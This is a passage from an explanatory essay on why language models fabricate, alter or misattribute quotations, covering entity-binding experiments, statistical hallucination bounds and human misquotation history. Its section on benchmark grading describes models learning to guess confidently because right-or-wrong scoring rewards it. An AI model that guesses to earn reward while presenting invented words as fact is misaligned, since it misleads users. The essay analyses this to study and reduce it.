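| An engineer known only locally | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10% | 90% |

The risk depends on the subject as well as the person. If the president has no well-known sentences about river management, q will be close to zero for a request on that subject, even though the name is just as familiar.

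The prediction applies only to requests that name a speaker, so it doesn't imply that moderately famous people receive most of the false quotations in circulation. Users probably ask about the most famous people more often, and when a model chooses the speakers, it may tend to choose prominent ones, as in the false news stories of *VEX-Bench*. A request for a news story may also fail to trigger the default that made Claude decline to name a paper by Batson. If so, having an unfamiliar name would do little to protect someone from invented quotations.

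Researchers could test the prediction using a chat model with public training data. They would count how often each person's name and exact words appear in the data. At each level of fame, they would choose some people who are often quoted word for word and others whose views mostly appear in paraphrase, so that fame and repetition vary separately. They would then ask the model for an exact quotation from each person, search the training data for it, and record whether it was correct, altered, fabricated or misattributed, or whether the model declined.

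False quotations should become more common as names become more familiar, if the number of repeated sentences stays the same. Among equally familiar people, they should become rarer as the sentences recur more often. The familiar-name feature should predict whether the model attempts a quotation, but not whether the words are real. Weakening the feature should turn many false quotations into refusals. If the model invented quotations just as often for names it didn't recognise, the prediction would fail, and the demands of the prompt or genre would explain them better.

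An even stricter version would insert invented people into training text, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Researchers could then set how often a name appears separately from how often each of that person's sentences appears. They would also have to post-train the model, because the default to decline appears to come from post-training. No published study seems to have run either version.

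### How a model tracks who said what in a supplied text

Recognising a name matters most when a model answers from memory. If the words and the speaker are both in the input, the model has to match them correctly. A failure of this binding could produce an error like the one ChatGPT made when it credited Yulia Svyrydenko's words to Volodymyr Zelensky.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with short passages. One states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal tag, which they called a *binding ID*, and that it answers by finding the attribute whose tag matches the person's. In their account, the tag is a vector added to the one for the word itself:

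activity at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + tag for pair 2

If this is right, swapping the tags should make the model swap its answers. The researchers estimated the average difference between the tags of the two pairs from 500 samples. They added it at one word and subtracted it at the other, without changing the text. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still answered in line with the text.

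| Change to the model's activity | Right about the first person | Right about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers because the members of each pair matched again. The random vectors had almost no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change. In another test, accuracy fell to about 50% when two pairs had nearly identical tags, no better than guessing between the two.

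This is unusually clean evidence that a model uses a specific internal link. It is less clear that quotations work the same way, because the countries in these tests are single tokens and a quotation is a whole sentence. Feng and Steinhardt included one task with sentence-long descriptions of people, but they did not expect swapping the descriptions' tags to work. Tag vectors transplanted from that task into the capitals task gave 47% accuracy, where chance was 33%. Vectors from three tasks with one-word attributes gave 71% to 87%. They also found that a model answering multiple-choice questions used a different method, combining the label and the option directly.

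### Long lists and crowded transcripts

Binding becomes messier when a model has more people to track. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on passages such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", extended to as many as 20 groups. The usual explanation was that a model finds an answer by its group's place in the list. The researchers suspected that models also use the words themselves. To test this, they copied internal activity from one passage into the model while it processed another, and designed each pair of passages so that each possible method would lead to a different answer.

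They found that models combine three methods. A *positional* signal points to a place in the list, such as the second group. A *lexical* signal looks for whatever accompanies the word in the question, and a *reflexive* signal points directly to the answer word. The researchers express the score of the candidate in group i as

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

where P, L and R are the groups indicated by the three signals and each w is a weight. A term in square brackets equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on P, so the positional signal also gives some support to the neighbouring groups. The curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. In Gemma 2 2B, this formula matched the model's output probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating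 all the groups as equally likely.

For groups in the middle of a 20-item list, the positional signal accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers after the intervention. Answers that none of the three signals explained tended to come from groups near the place that the positional signal indicated. The lexical and reflexive signals usually compensate for this weakness in the middle of a list. When they don't, the results suggest that a model summarising a long panel discussion would tend to give Quill the words of someone who spoke just before or after her. A preference for famous speakers would instead lead the model to give words to the best-known person in the text, wherever that person spoke. An audit could compare the two patterns without looking inside the model.

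The researchers also put filler sentences between the groups, which at first changed the model's behaviour little. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal had weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

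Others have found similar limits. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used an automated method on Gemma 2 2B and found that the positional explanation worked near the ends of a list but failed in the middle. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that the components that handle two entities in Llama 3.1 8B do not reproduce the model's behaviour when there are more than two. The exchange experiment with Alice and Bob is therefore weak evidence about how models handle an article with a dozen speakers.

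### When the right pairing is present but unused

These interventions show how binding works, but not necessarily why a model makes mistakes on its own. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied such mistakes in 16 models. Each passage paired eight nouns with eight actions, followed by 64 random tokens and then a question about one noun. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the right action. They then applied it to new questions that the model had got wrong.

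In the 14 models with enough errors to study, the probe found the right pairing in about 32% of those cases on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight actions. When the researchers kept a passage the same and asked about a different noun, the probe's answer tended to change accordingly, so it wasn't just detecting which actions the passage mentioned. Steering towards the probe's answer also raised accuracy in all eight models tested. This means that in some cases the model had the right pairing in a usable form but still gave the wrong one.

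The results ranged from roughly chance in the weakest models to 65% in OPT-1.3B. In most of the errors, the probe did not find the right pairing, which may have been absent or stored in a form this simple probe couldn't detect. The task is also becoming too easy. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the 16 models, answered about 98% of the questions correctly, which left too few errors to analyse.

More capable systems can still mistake one person for another when the text is ambiguous. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) found that assistants from every model family tested sometimes chose the right action but applied it to the wrong target, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. Similarly, a model using a news archive that includes two politicians with the same surname could copy a quotation perfectly but attribute it to the wrong one.

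### The closest studies of speakers and quotations

Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, gave three audio language models recordings of six people reading in turn, and asked what one of them talked about. The models described the right passage 6% to 16% of the time, which is worse than guessing because some descriptions matched none of the passages. When Das forced 100 attention heads to attend to one passage, the models described that passage in 91% to 99% of trials.

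Das also chose heads by testing text models on a written version of the task. Intervening on these heads in the audio models still directed the description to the chosen passage 81% to 95% of the time. In one of the three models, intervening on 100 randomly chosen heads worked 45% of the time, so the choice of heads mattered less there. The results suggest that text models have a mechanism for selecting one passage among several, and that a model can have this mechanism and still describe the wrong speaker. But the written passages had labels such as "Segment 1" instead of speakers' names, and the intervention supplied the location of the right passage, which a model has to find itself when it attributes a quotation.

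*Who Says What* (2026) examined four models that process video with sound and found that they use abstract internal tags, much as text models do, to link speech to the people on screen. When this linking fails, the model assigns an utterance to the wrong person on screen. This error is close to a misattributed quotation, although the model also has to match a voice to a face, which a model reading a transcript doesn't have to do.

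The best system in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) identified the speakers of quotations in novels with 94.5% accuracy. An analysis of its internal activity suggests that it does better on difficult cases by retaining, over long stretches of text, information about whom expressions such as "she" refer to. News stories pose the same difficulty when they introduce a minister by name and continue with "she added" several paragraphs later. The system only labels quotations already in the text, so it can misattribute a quotation but cannot invent or alter one.

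Binding research has hardly studied such text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies how models update a pairing when something changes, using lettered boxes with one-word contents and a single swap. In an article, "she" may refer to three different people in three paragraphs. No published study appears to have traced a chat model while it writes a quotation, from memory or from a document.

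## The mathematical argument: rare facts and rewards for guessing

Experiments on internal activity apply only to the models examined, whereas the minimum rate of false statements that Kalai and Vempala derived from one-off facts holds for any model that meets certain conditions. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can decline. They also argued that false answers persist after post-training because of how developers grade models. A revised version of the 2025 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. None of these papers deals with quotations, which fit their assumptions unusually well in some respects and badly in others.

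### Arbitrary facts and calibrated models

The main results concern *arbitrary facts*, which a model can't infer from anything else it has learned. Kalai and Vempala give the example of what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. The inequality 572 < 120,523 is not arbitrary, since a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it. Dora Quill's exact words in a lecture seem closer to an arbitrary fact than to something a model could work out.

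The results also assume that the model is *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a model generates. If the model is calibrated, the statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million each also have an average frequency of one in a million in real text. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since a forecaster who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated.

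Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. If the statements to which a model assigns higher probability made up a larger share of its output than of real text, scaling down their probabilities would lower the training loss. Little of this mismatch should therefore remain once training has settled at a low loss. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits this explanation.

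### A thousand quotations

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 quotations, counting repeats. Of these, 300 appear only once, and the other 700 are 100 well-known sentences quoted seven times each. A fact that appears exactly once is a *singleton*, so the singleton rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the singleton rate to estimate the chance that the next quotation from the same kind of text will be one the model has never seen. To see why, we can remove one of the 1,000 appearances at random and treat it as the next quotation. It will be missing from the remaining 999 only if it was a singleton, and the chance of that is exactly 30%.

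A calibrated model has to generate unseen quotations at least about as often as new text contains them, which here means 30% of the time. But nothing in its training distinguishes the real unseen quotations from the false ones, which are far more numerous. Nearly all of that 30% will therefore be false, even if every quotation in the training text is genuine. A program that only repeated quotations from its training text would avoid these errors, but it would give zero probability to 30% of the quotations in new text. That would make it a bad predictor, and pre-training selects for good prediction.

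Kalai and Vempala state their simplest bound as follows. It holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the documents contain no errors and at most one arbitrary fact each, that they are independent samples from an unchanging source, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

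The bound in Kalai and colleagues allows for prompts and abstention:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is now the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. In the proof, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible answers.

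The third term on the right is large when N is small. The table assumes perfect calibration, a very large number of wrong answers and a singleton rate of 30%.

| Training examples (N) | Size of the third term | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | None |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | None |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 18% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 28.5% |

With 1,000 quotations, we should expect 30% from a calibrated model, but the newer theorem guarantees nothing. The older bound guarantees about 8% under its narrower assumptions. Real training sets are large enough that the third term hardly matters.

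Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training text and spreads its guesses evenly over the possible answers to everything else. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate from the same assumptions. Real models may do much worse, because they don't memorise perfectly. A sentence that appears four times isn't a singleton, but the models Wei and colleagues trained began to reproduce passages exactly only after about 16 copies.

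Nobody seems to have measured the singleton rate of quotations, the share that appear only once in the training text. A minister's statement printed in 50 newspapers is not a singleton, but a remark at a town meeting may well be. Kalai and colleagues mention notes from such meetings as a likely source of one-off facts. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which could turn some repeated quotations into singletons. More data wouldn't necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a few common items and many rare ones, the share that occurs once stays about the same as the collection grows.

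*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that researchers can estimate hallucination rates from simple statistics of the training data if a model is calibrated well enough. In controlled experiments, however, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the exact relationship between singletons, miscalibration and false statements varied considerably with the data and the type and size of model. They therefore rely only on its general direction. A count of singletons is probably more useful for comparing kinds of fact than for predicting how many quotations a given model will get wrong.

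### Telling real sentences from false ones

The newer proof links writing to a different task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the items are real statements and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. We look up the probability that it gives to each statement and count the statement as "valid" if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is now the total number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

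err ≥ 2 × (share of the test that the model gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. A model that can't tell real statements from false ones gets half of the test wrong. If it is calibrated and falsehoods greatly outnumber valid statements, almost everything it writes will be false.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see with a single quotation. Take the earlier estimate of about 33 million false versions for one real sentence, which puts the threshold at one in 33 million. The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test:

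- It may put a false sentence above the threshold. That sentence makes up only one in 67 million of the test, because the false sentences share half of the items. But the model writes it at least once in every 33 million attempts, or twice as often.
- It may put the real sentence below the threshold. Real sentences make up half of the test but all of the error-free training text, so their share of that text is again twice their share of the test. A calibrated model has to put as much probability below the threshold as real text does. The real sentence can take up only a tiny part of it, so the rest goes to false sentences.

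The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also covers facts that aren't in the training text. Training can't depend on an answer the model never saw, so we can imagine that someone draws the right answer at random after training has finished. Whatever probabilities the model has learned, it will then get half of the test items about that fact wrong on average. In the example, 30% of the test concerns unseen quotations, so the model gets at least about 15% of the whole test wrong. Doubling this gives 30%, which is again the Good–Turing figure.

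By the theorem, a model that fails the test will write falsehoods, but a model can pass almost all of the test and still write them often. One false sentence out of 33 million, such as "Luke, I am your father", barely affects the test result, even if the model writes that sentence most of the time.

The link to classification also covers errors unrelated to rarity. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is more than two words back. If half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

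They suggest that a similar weakness may cause invented references, since few published titles should be singletons but a neural network stores them less reliably than a database does. Altered versions of widely repeated quotations could have the same cause, as could misattributions that result from faulty binding. For such errors, however, the theorem only restates the problem. It implies that a model that can't separate Quill's words from Henrik Aas's will sometimes mix them up, but it doesn't explain why the model can't separate them.

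### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer rather than invent something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 0.3 chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0. However unsure the model is, some guess has a higher expected score than declining.

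A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the guess with a 0.3 chance scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, apparently by mistake. The *Nature* version has 3.)

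| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.3 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The calculation is simple, but the argument depends on whether developers choose models by such scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an unhelpful answer can score lower than a fair one that contains hallucinations.

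Kalai and colleagues also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2%, so it answered fewer correctly (16.0%) but also far fewer incorrectly (20.8%). o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would score −56 per 100 questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it almost stopped declining. Its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by about 56, so most of its earlier refusals had avoided wrong answers.

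In another experiment, four models from different companies answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined to answer if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. Developers could also use such a scoring rule as a reward in training.

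This explanation fits some invented quotations better than others. A blind guess at Quill's sentence has about a 1 in 33 million chance of being right, so a model gains almost nothing by fabricating a quotation if the grader checks every word. Guessing the speaker is more rewarding. When GPT-5.1 named an author in the test by Berman and colleagues, it was right about 31% of the time, close to the 0.3 in the example. Right-or-wrong grading therefore offers a direct explanation for misattributed quotations, and for altered ones if a model has a fair chance of correctly reproducing a sentence it half remembers.

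To explain fabricated quotations, the argument needs a further assumption. One possibility is that graders don't check the wording, so a plausible sentence earns as much as a real one. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. Another possibility is that a model learns to guess on short factual questions and carries the habit over to quotations. Both seem likely, but the benchmark scores don't test either.

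### Objections and replies

The bound applies to calibrated models, which in practice means base models, but people mostly get their quotations from chat assistants. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in a section headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", where they point out that post-training may make a model less calibrated. They add in the *Nature* version that a well-aligned model *should* be poorly calibrated. The singleton rate therefore sets no minimum hallucination rate for ChatGPT or Claude, but it does explain why their base models start out with a tendency to invent.

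A model can also avoid every error by declining to answer, which is why OpenAI, in its summary of the 2025 paper, also by Kalai and colleagues, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. Such a program isn't calibrated, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. A calibrated base model declines only about as often as the text it learned from, and writers rarely stop mid-sentence to say they don't know the rest. Adding refusals to the training text wouldn't remove the errors either, since the newer bound already accounts for refusals.

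It is less clear that quotations count as arbitrary facts, because someone who knows Quill's opinions can predict much of what she would say about a new dam. Kalai and Vempala discuss the similar case of people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model may learn such habits and hallucinate less about them. But opinions restrict the content of a sentence much more than its wording. If Quill's views and style rule out 999 of every 1,000 candidate sentences, about 33,000 remain, and the term 2/|E| in the newer bound is still only 0.00006.

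The simplest theorem requires the remaining candidates to be equally likely, which they won't be. Kalai and Vempala have another version in which some unseen statements may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and it multiplies the third term of their bound by r. With 33 million false sentences for each real one and r = 1,000, that term is still under one percentage point. The objection is stronger for very short quotations, such as a minister's "No comment", which a model could easily guess.

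The newer proof assumes that there is only one way to write each fact, which is true of exact quotations but seldom true of other facts. It also assumes that each question has only one right answer, but a request for "a quotation from Dora Quill about rivers" has as many right answers as she has recorded sentences on the subject. A model that knew just one of them could give it every time. The singleton bound therefore fits a question about what she said on a particular evening much better than it fits this open request.

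The argument also doesn't cover quotations that a model takes from a document in its input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors in these, because software could compare them with the source and discard any that don't match. The false quotations that journalists blamed on summarising and editing tools therefore need another explanation. Grading may still play a part when a search finds nothing useful, since a test that gives no credit for declining to answer also rewards guessing in that case.

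The bound limits the total rate of false statements but doesn't determine which ones a model makes. A model makes one error whether it credits Quill's sentence to Aas, to a president or to nobody in particular. The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct spreads its wrong answers evenly, so if it had to name speakers, it would be as likely to name an obscure person as a famous one. Real models seem to favour the famous, which the mathematics doesn't predict.

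## How people alter and misassign quotations, and how far models resemble them

People favour famous speakers too. The British writer Nigel Rees coined the term *Churchillian Drift* for the way a quotation moves from its originator to someone better known. A Way with Words' *Churchillian Drift* takes his definition from a 2009 article, in which he says that Churchill or Napoleon gets the credit for what a lesser-known political figure said, and that the same happens in all fields. If models do this as well, they may have learned it from text that people wrote, or they may do it through a process of their own. Human misattributions are a useful comparison because researchers can often date each step.

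### The pull of a famous name

Richard Langworth, who has edited four books of authenticated Churchill quotations, estimates in Air & Space's *The Illustrious History of Misquoting Winston Churchill* that at least 80 famous sayings attributed to Churchill may not be his. In one, Lady Astor tells him that if she were his wife she would poison his coffee, and he answers that if he were her husband he would drink it. According to the article, Astor was probably talking to Churchill's friend F. E. Smith, who may have been repeating an old joke. An American newspaper printed a version of the joke in 1899 about a woman who disliked a man's cigar.

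People may credit the same saying to several different people over time. In a quotation from 1875, the French lawyer Anselme Batbie doubts the heart of anyone who isn't a republican at twenty, and the mind of anyone who still is one after thirty. Professor Buzzkill's *Quote or No Quote* explains that Batbie was never well known outside France. In the twentieth century people credited versions of the line to Guizot, Disraeli, Shaw, Bismarck and Mark Twain, and eventually to Churchill, who left no record of having said it.

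Garson O'Toole, who traces quotations on his website Quote Investigator, told Michigan Public (2017) that quotations are misattributed to Twain because people who hear that a line is his are "prepared to laugh at it". A famous name makes a quotation work better, so people have a reason to pass on the version that has one. Some people also make quotations up. According to WGBH (2017), people have used spurious quotations to portray Lincoln as an opponent of Prohibition and as a champion of labour rights, but most misattributions weren't meant to deceive anyone. The governor of Texas seems to have made an honest mistake in 2018 when he tweeted a line about the fascists of the future as Churchill's. The International Churchill Society (2018) reported that nobody has ever documented the line as Churchill's.

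According to Big Think, O'Toole calls people like Twain, Churchill and Dorothy Parker "flypaper figures". His evidence probably exaggerates how strongly they attract quotations, because he investigates quotations that readers ask about, and readers tend to ask about those with famous names attached. Hardly anyone would notice if a line moved from one forgotten speaker to another.

### O'Toole's mechanisms

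O'Toole is the pen name of Gregory Sullivan, who formerly taught and researched computer science at Johns Hopkins University. His 2017 book *Hemingway Didn't Say That* proposes ten mechanisms behind misquotation. *That Wasn't Twain*, a *New York Times* article syndicated in the Qatar Tribune, lists them. The right-hand column sorts them by type of invented quotation.

| Mechanism | What happens | Usual result |
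|---|---|---|
| Synthesis and streamlining | People simplify a statement as they repeat it | Altered |
| Ventriloquy | A remark about someone's work fits so well that readers take it for that person's own words | Misattributed |
| Textual proximity | A famous person's name or picture appears near the words | Misattributed |
| Real-world proximity | Someone with a connection to the real speaker gets the credit | Misattributed |
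| Similar names | Readers confuse the speaker with someone whose name is similar | Misattributed |
| Capture | A famous person repeats a lesser-known person's line and gets the credit | Misattributed |
| Host | A person attracts quotations just by being famous | Misattributed |
| Historical fiction | A character based on a real person speaks the line in a film or novel | Misattributed |
| Proverbial wisdom | Nobody knows the source, and the line becomes a proverb | No speaker |
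| Concoction | Someone makes the quotation up, deliberately or not | Fabricated |

Seven of the ten mechanisms leave real words with the wrong speaker, and only one produces words from nothing. Fabrication could still be common, because the list doesn't show how often each mechanism occurs. The book also can't be used to estimate how often familiar quotations are false, because O'Toole chose mostly false ones for it. Zwicky (2017), in *No, they didn’t say that*, reprints parts of a review by Ben Yagoda, who notes that many of the quotations on the website turn out to be genuine.

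Streamlining usually makes a line shorter and neater. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Said It?* gives the example of the baseball manager Leo Durocher, who said some nice guys were "all over there. In seventh place." People remember this as "Nice guys finish last." Synthesis can also join phrases that the speaker used separately. Sherlock Holmes often says "elementary" and "my dear Watson", but *Memes Online* (Simmons, Adamic and Adar, 2011) points out that he never says "Elementary, my dear Watson."

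Several mechanisms can alter or misassign the same line. In the 1954 film *The Country Girl*, Bing Crosby's character says that "just about anybody can face a crisis" and that everyday living is the rough part. A 1971 theatre textbook, apparently quoting from memory, gave the line as "Any idiot can face a crisis", followed by a remark that day-to-day living wears you out. It credited the screenplay to Clifford Odets and called him the chief American heir of Anton Chekhov's dramatic tradition. By 1981 someone had credited the line to Chekhov. O'Toole suspects textual proximity, ventriloquy or both, since Chekhov's name appeared near the line and the thought suits his plays.

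O'Toole hadn't found the film when he published this history in 2013. A reader told him about it more than two years later. Odets wrote the play the film is based on, but the line isn't in a 1951 edition of the play, so O'Toole now credits George Seaton, who wrote the screenplay. Even a careful trace gives only the earliest source found so far.

### "Lies, damned lies, and statistics"

Mark Twain credited the phrase "lies, damned lies, and statistics" to the British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli. It doesn't appear in Disraeli's works, and the earliest known versions date from after his death in 1881.

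| Date | Source | Wording | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1885 | The journal *Nature* | "simple liars, damned liars, and experts" | An unnamed lawyer who had become a judge |
| June 1891 | A letter to the *National Observer* | A fib, a downright lie and statistics | None |
| October 1891 | Newspaper reports about the politician Sir Charles Dilke | Fibs, lies and statistics | Dilke |
| 1894 | A surgeon's address to the American Medical Association | "lies, damned lies, and statistics" | None, since he calls it proverbial |
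| 1896 | J. A. Baines in a statistical journal, quoting the politician Leonard Courtney | The same phrase | A "wise statesman" |
| 1907 | Twain's autobiography in the *North American Review* | The same phrase | Disraeli |
| Later | Popular use | The same phrase | Often Twain |

An earlier version of the joke was about expert witnesses. The statistician Robert Giffen explained in 1892 that someone had recently adapted it "to throw dirt upon statistics". The wording settled by the mid-1890s, but people kept attributing the joke to different speakers. Twain never claimed the line. He credited it to someone else, wrongly as far as anyone can tell, and people later credited it to him, which O'Toole calls capture.

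Such traces depend on searchable archives. Yagoda notes that an ordinary web search turns up more bad information than good, whereas Google Books and newspaper databases let a researcher look for exact wording in millions of dated texts. But someone may have told the statistics joke for years before anyone printed it.

### Quotations copied online

Archives preserve the histories of famous quotations. To study more ordinary ones, researchers have used MemeTracker, a collection of quotations from news sites and blogs that Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg presented in 2009. According to Stanford SNAP's *About MemeTracker*, it drew on about 900,000 stories and posts a day from a million online sources. The software grouped similarly worded quotations, so each group should contain the different versions of one statement.

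Simmons and colleagues studied 310,547 distinct quotations in 71,568 groups, from the months around the 2008 US presidential election. One group began with a sentence in Barack Obama's convention speech, in which he said that John McCain "won't even follow him to the cave" where bin Laden lives. *The New York Times* quoted it correctly, but the wording was wrong in 84% of mentions, with "go to the cave" as a typical error. Apparently one or more people live-blogging the speech misheard or mistyped the sentence, and other writers copied them instead of checking the speech.

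The researchers distinguished *reframing*, which trims a quotation or adds more of the original at either end, from *alteration*, which changes the words inside it. Among posts that linked to their source, blogs copied quotations exactly more often than mainstream news sites did. When news sites changed a quotation, they more often reframed it, as one would expect of journalists who shorten quotations for readability or go back to the source for more. Changes made by blogs were somewhat more likely to be alterations. The linked posts made up only about 3% of all mentions, so these patterns may not hold for the rest.

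Quotations grew longer before interest in them peaked and shorter afterwards, possibly because people were copying copies. To check, the researchers looked at 8,091 blog posts about 125 *New York Times* articles, where nearly everyone was quoting directly from the article. These quotations did not lengthen at first, and they later shortened less than the others had. Most of the pattern therefore seems to depend on several rounds of copying.

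Grouping quotations by wording can merge separate remarks by different people. One group combined Obama's remark about lipstick on a pig in September 2008 with a very similar one by McCain in February 2007. Both remarks are genuine, but a careless fact-checker who found only one could accuse a writer of misattribution for quoting the other.

Omodei, Poibeau and Cointet (2012), in *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis*, used the same collection to estimate how often a copy introduces a version that nobody has published before. Their formulas give these rates:

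| Mentions so far | New version differs by one word | New version differs more, usually because of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.19% | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Popular quotations may change less because they are easier to repeat, or because writers have seen them so often that they notice mistakes. But a low rate of change doesn't mean the quotation is accurate. A blogger who copied Obama's sentence with "go to the cave" would count as having perfectly copied an existing version. The data also exclude any version that appeared fewer than five times, so most one-off slips are missing.

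Length matters as well. One-word changes were most common in quotations of around eight words, and Omodei and colleagues fitted this formula for a quotation of *l* words:

chance of a one-word change = 0.004 + 0.046 × (l − 5) × e^(−0.423 l)

The exponential represents the chance that a writer types the quotation from memory, which falls with length because copying and pasting becomes more attractive. The factor (l − 5) represents the growing chance of a memory error beyond about five words, and 0.004 covers deliberate changes. The formula gives about 0.9% at eight words and 0.4% at 20. It fits the data well, but nobody observed how the bloggers copied, so the memory explanation is an assumption.

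### Which words people replace

Single words change in a fairly regular way. Lerique and Roth (2016), in *The semantic drift of quotations in blogspace*, a preprint of a 2018 journal article, filtered the same collection down to 6,177 cases in which one word had replaced another. For each kind of word they calculated

susceptibility = times replaced ÷ times expected if writers replaced words at random

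Common words scored about 0.5 and rare words about 1.5. Writers also tended to replace long words and words that people learn late in childhood. The new words were typically shorter, more common and learned earlier than chance would predict. In one quotation about a Burmese general, "foolish with power" became "crazy with power". People learn "crazy" almost four years earlier than "foolish" on average, and it appeared about six times as often in the collection.

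At least two thirds of the replacement words weren't true synonyms. For example, McCain said "I admire Senator Obama", but some sites quoted him as saying "I respect Senator Obama", which is less warm. Changes like this keep the general meaning but slightly change the speaker's attitude.

The researchers had to infer which version each writer had copied. They tried 16 sets of rules and got similar results with each. When they checked 100 of the replacements by hand, 87 were valid. Their figures describe which words writers change when they change only one, and exclude exact copies and heavier rewriting.

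### Memory for wording and memory for sources

When writers alter quotations, they tend to replace harder words with easier ones, much as people recall easier words more readily from lists. Lerique and Roth take this as a sign that the writers were partly reconstructing the quotations from memory, and laboratory work makes that explanation plausible.

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to people, interrupted them, and asked whether a test sentence matched one they had heard. In one passage a man sent a letter to Galileo. If the test came immediately, listeners could detect changes in both wording and meaning. After another 80 syllables, or less than half a minute, they still noticed when Galileo had become the sender, but their answers were close to chance when only the sentence's form had changed, such as from active to passive.

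Lerique and Roth describe 1990 experiments by Mary Potter and Linda Lombardi, which suggest that even when people repeat a sentence immediately, they rebuild it from a set of words they remember. If another word with a suitable meaning is fresh in their minds, it can end up in the recalled sentence. Lists of related words can also make people falsely remember a word that wasn't there, with a likelihood nearly proportional to how strongly the listed words bring the missing one to mind.

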